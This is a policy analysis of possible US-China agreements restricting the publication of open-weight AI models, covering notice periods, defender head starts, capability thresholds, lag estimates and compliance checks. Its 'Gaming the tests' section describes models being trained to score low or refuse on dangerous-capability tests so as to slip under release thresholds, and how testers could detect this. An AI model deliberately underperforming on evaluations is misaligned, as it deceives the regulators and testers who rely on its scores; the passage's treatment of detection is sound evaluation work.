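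Private ownership of AI developers would be a smaller obstacle to an agreement than defining its limit narrowly enough. Governments don't command companies like Moonshot as they do navies, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must apply its bans to everyone on their territory, and inspectors visit private plants. Beijing could likewise apply an agreement to Chinese developers through its own law. However, a limit on publishing weights can't separate good uses from bad, as the convention does when it lets countries use chlorine to clean water but not as a weapon.

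Biology is a closer comparison than nuclear material because a germ culture and a weight file are both small, easy to reproduce and useful for legitimate work. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden because it needed only secret laboratories, whereas a developer that broke a promise not to publish weights would normally do so in public. Other governments could find the files within hours, but anyone else could find them just as quickly.

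## What could an agreement on open-weight release contain, and could it be checked?

Proposals for joint rules on publishing weights range from regular meetings between experts to a permanent ban on releasing models with certain capabilities. The mildest would place almost no burden on developers but would not delay any releases. Stricter rules could delay releases, but only until someone outside the agreement published an equally capable model.

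### Proposals from mildest to strictest

#### A working group, advance notice and shared tests

In The Wire China, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper proposed a technical working group. American and Chinese experts, advised by leading developers, would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. If that went well, they could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and eventually agree on red lines. Loke and Casper think this is a good subject for two governments that distrust each other, because both want open models to thrive and because anyone can examine a published model.

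*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would keep open-source policy out of negotiations. It proposes a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as hacking and weapons, with no negotiated limits. MacCarthy and Schonander could probably accept a working group that compared tests, but not one that prepared release rules.

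A notice rule would require developers to warn other governments before publishing weights. Some companies already announce their plans. The French developer Mistral launched Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all published weights on the day they announced a model. A notice period would therefore slow them down.

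The United States would also have to change its approach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that Trump's framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models once they are released.

Testers could use the notice period to run a common set of tests. Özcan and colleagues want government AI institutes to set risk thresholds, document their testing methods and coordinate across borders. China is outside the existing network of government testers, so it would have to join it or make a separate arrangement.

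#### A delay for defenders

A stricter agreement would postpone publication while defenders used the model to find and fix weaknesses. Closed developers have already tried this. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI gave a wider group of vetted defenders access to its rival model, Axios reported in May. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the American think tank IAPS, supports this kind of early access.

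The head start ends when someone publishes comparable weights. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that a model due at the end of August was likely to make the threat much worse. He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers follow the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers. A developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, or let them experiment in a controlled environment without holding a copy. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* objects that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed while they wait for the best tools.

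#### Thresholds and permanent bans

An agreement could set common thresholds that determine which models have to wait for release. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers publish most models freely but restrict those that exceed an agreed level of risk. In their example from 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make dangerous weapons. The May update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard existed for comparing the two models.

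Companies that depend on open releases would object if competitors with closed models helped set the thresholds. An agreement could not simply adopt DeepSeek's own tiers, because they loosen whenever another company publishes a stronger model.

The Chinese scholar Huang Li's list of models that nobody may publish would be a permanent ban. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that such a ban would be hard to sustain, because a new level of ability is expensive to reach at first but quickly becomes cheaper. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip in a couple of years, so enforcing the ban would mean watching more and more people. Toner prefers to treat the time before an ability becomes cheap as an "adaptation buffer" in which society prepares, and supports short delays that lengthen it.

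*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and track chips to check compliance. This could prevent the most dangerous weights from existing, but it would also stop closed developers from building such models, so far more companies would oppose it.

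### How much time would restraint buy?

If one developer withholds a model, the time gained lasts until the next developer publishes an equally capable one. Analysts can estimate this gain by ordering developers by when they would reach the same level of capability and measuring the time between them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. At those lags, if a closed model reached a dangerous level of ability on day 0, Moonshot would publish an equal model on day 93 and Amazon on day 177.

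Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, and another Chinese company might follow about 35 days later, as GLM-5.3 was due at the end of August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the two models tied on a general index of ability.

Mistral stands in for developers outside both countries. In *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Maier (2026) called Mistral Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China in early November, but it scored only 26 on that index's current version, while K3.1 Pro had scored 46 on a slightly earlier version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These scores don't show how long Mistral would need to catch up, so the table's date for its release of an equal model, day 365, is an assumption.

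| Who withholds the model | Who publishes first | Day of publication | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Moonshot | 93 | None |
| Moonshot alone | Another Chinese developer | 128 | 35 days |
| All American developers | Moonshot | 93 | None |
| All Chinese developers | Amazon | 177 | 84 days |
| All American and Chinese developers | Mistral | 365 (assumed) | 272 days |

The calculation also assumes that every developer keeps its present distance from the frontier and publishes as soon as it can, that a model has the dangerous ability whenever its general score is high enough, and that nobody leaks the weights.

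On these numbers, American restraint alone gains no time, because Chinese developers publish first. Chinese restraint alone gains less than three months. A joint agreement gains about nine months, but that figure depends entirely on how quickly a developer in a third country can catch up.

#### Changing the assumptions

Mistral may be faster than the table assumes. It calls Large 4 "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3 on an index of coding agents, and it published that model's weights 94 days after Moonshot published K3's. If Mistral could match every dangerous ability that quickly, a joint agreement would gain 94 days, only ten more than Chinese restraint alone. If Mistral needed 18 months from day 0, the gain would be about 15 months.

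The delay would also be shorter if several developers were outside the agreement. Suppose three of them would each need nine months on average after Moonshot's planned release, with a chance of success that stayed constant over time. The first would then publish after three months on average. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since developers seldom catch up in the first few weeks, but it shows why an agreement can't deal with Mistral alone.

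Leaks would also reduce the time gained. If the withheld weights had a 5% chance of leaking each month, they would have a 37% chance of leaking within nine months, and the average gain would fall from nine months to about seven.

A general change in the lag matters less. If every open-weight developer took two months longer to reach the closed frontier, defenders would have two more months in every row, but withholding a model would gain no more time than before.

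The agreement could also change how developers outside China behave, because customers who lost access to Chinese weights would look elsewhere. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral already courts businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several Western companies released open models within one week last autumn. But developers outside China can also learn from published Chinese models, so fewer Chinese releases might slow them down. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

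#### Would defenders finish in time?

Extra months help only if defenders use them. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before capable attackers obtain an equivalent model in some other way:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the delay, 1/μ is the defenders' average time to deploy, and 1/λ is the attackers' average time to find a substitute, all in years. Commey's illustrative values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 give averages of about five months for defenders and 13 months for attackers.

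If defenders get the closed model on day 0, the formula gives them a 42% chance when nobody withholds weights, 59% with Chinese restraint and 70% with joint restraint. For a hospital that needs two years on average, the chance is 11% without restraint and only 26% with a joint agreement. These figures are examples rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured how quickly real attackers find substitutes or defenders deploy protection.

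Helping defenders work faster could therefore help as much as a longer delay. Lawfare notes that developers have to test software fixes carefully because a faulty one can cause wide disruption, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a public-private clearinghouse that checks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey also suggests ending a delay when practical milestones are met, such as tested fixes, instead of on a fixed date.

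### Could anyone check compliance?

Anyone can test a model's weights once they are published, but by then it is too late to withdraw them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore emphasizes work before release. Under an agreement, governments would need to know what a model can do before its developer releases it.

#### Who would test?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has an obvious agency to oversee an agreement on open-weight release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution clearly controls model evaluation or release decisions. A June executive order began to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, but the tests are voluntary and several agencies want to run them. In China, ministries, security services and the armed forces all have an interest,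 but no agency has clear authority to judge frontier risks.

In the simplest arrangement, each country would test its own developers' models using agreed methods and share a short summary of the results. This would protect commercial secrets, but each government would have to trust the other's testers, who might want their own country's companies to succeed. A joint team could repeat a sample of the tests, perhaps in a third country such as Singapore. Özcan and colleagues point to the scientific board that advises the chemical weapons inspectorate as a model for keeping such tests up to date.

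#### Would developers hand over the weights?

A developer has good reason to refuse to give foreign testers its weights, since they could copy them or pass them to a competitor. Moonshot let foreign testers use K3 only through its service, which limited their tests. Testers could instead visit the developer and use its computers, so that the weights never leave the building. They could then retrain a copy and see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

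They would also need to know that the company later published the same model. The company could give them a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the weight file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so anyone could confirm after publication that the file was the one tested. Each compressed version would need its own fingerprint, and the method could not cover versions other people made later.

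#### Gaming the tests

Developers usually want high scores, and public test questions can end up in their training data. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, and the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also measures somewhat different skills, so training on test questions may not explain the whole change.

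Under a release threshold, a company that wants to publish its model's weights would instead benefit from a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, and could train the model to do badly on them or to refuse. Even ordinary refusals can hide ability and make scores a poor way to rank models by skill. Maier describes a test of finding and fixing software flaws on which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they declined the task, while Mistral Large 4 scored 82%.

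Testers would therefore have to retrain a copy first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They could also compare a model's results on one skill with its results on related ones. A model that writes excellent software but can't find a simple flaw in it should raise suspicion. Private test questions also help, but sharing them widely would make them public, which limits how closely two governments can check each other's work.

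#### Leaks, theft and ageing thresholds

Delaying release gives thieves more time to steal the weights and may give more people access to them. IAPS lists theft, distillation and unauthorised access as ways for attackers to get around restrictions. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sending the weights to approved researchers. Giving defenders access through a monitored service would be much safer than sending them copies, but less useful to those who can't send their data abroad.

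Thresholds need regular review too. A fixed threshold that covers two companies this year may cover 20 in three years, as the cost of reaching it falls. A threshold that rises with the best published model avoids this problem but can let the danger grow indefinitely. Commey suggests reviewing a release decision when new foreign weights appear, when running a model becomes much cheaper or when people find ways to remove its safeguards. An agreement could use the same triggers but require evidence that defenders were ready before anyone raised a threshold.

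### Objections and replies

#### Restriction may delay the wrong people

Commey argues mainly that withholding a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. With the illustrative values, a capable attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for an ordinary defender without early access. Publishing the model immediately would then help the defender slightly more, because the defender is less likely to have a substitute already.

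But unskilled attackers may have no other source, so publication would help them most. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a delay for defenders in 31%, keeping the model behind a controlled service in 18%, and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they don't establish which policy is most likely to be right, but they do show that a single rule for all models would often be wrong. The case for delay is much stronger if defenders can use the model in the meantime.

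#### Thresholds could protect closed companies

An agreement that limits only publication would let OpenAI and Anthropic keep selling access to abilities that Moonshot could not publish. Commey points out that closed companies gain customers and data from restrictions even when these do nothing for security. They may therefore favour more restriction than is good for society. Open-weight developers can favour too little, because they gain users from a release while other people are harmed by misuse.

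Negotiators could reduce closed companies' advantage by setting an end date for every delay and requiring those companies to test their services against the same thresholds. They could also require a closed company that sells a restricted ability to offer it to vetted defenders at a modest price. These measures would not remove the advantage completely, because a monitored service is safer than a free download and would pass some tests that the weights failed.

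#### Poorer countries could lose access

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) objects that early access to Mythos Preview went to companies already large enough to be invited, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Özcan and colleagues accept that strict thresholds could leave most of the world without the strongest models.

The best reply is to include access to the model for other countries in the agreement. Each member could nominate hospitals, utilities and its national computer emergency team, and richer members could pay for these organisations' use of the model. Poorer countries would still depend on a foreign service during the delay, but they have fewer people to repair systems after an attack, so they could gain more than most from the extra time.

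#### Some developers would stay outside

The calculation above shows how much one outsider can matter. An agreement could let its members end a delay once an outsider published an equal model. Companies that complied would then not lose customers indefinitely, but any outsider with an equal model could end the delay by publishing it.

It would therefore be worth involving France from the beginning. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Washington could make participation a condition for buying more American chips, much as nuclear exporters required inspection, but letting France and Mistral help write the rules would probably cause less resentment. Mistral has already accepted the principle of restricting access to some extent, since it gives a less moderated version of Large 4 only to vetted partners.

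### What could labs do without their governments?

Companies have begun to cooperate on defence. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI), proposes principles for a joint response. Developers could also publish their release thresholds, commit to a notice period and let outside testers check a model before releasing its weights.

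#### Competition law

A company can normally decide alone to withhold a model, but competitors that agree to withhold theirs risk breaking antitrust law, because the agreement could amount to a cartel that limits supply. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price, and rejected its argument that such competition would endanger the public. EU and Chinese law can exempt some agreements that bring wider benefits, but the companies would have to show that theirs qualified.

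Sharing security information carries much less antitrust risk. American competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could normally exchange technical details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Labs could probably also develop tests together, if each made its own decision about release. A joint delay in releasing models would be legally safer under a law that required it, or under a narrow exemption like the one the Manhattan Institute proposes for American open-model developers.

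#### Export law

Labs in different countries can exchange published tests freely. The exemption the Wassenaar members adopted in 2017 also makes it easier to report vulnerabilities across borders. Unpublished methods are harder to share. Z.ai is on the American Entity List, so an American lab might need a licence to send it technical help, even if the aim was to make GLM safer.

Sending unreleased weights to a foreign tester could also require permission. The United States no longer has controls on closed weights, but China's draft rules might require Moonshot to get a licence before sending a restricted model to London. Testing the model in Beijing would avoid exporting the weights, though the British testers might still need approval to take detailed results home.
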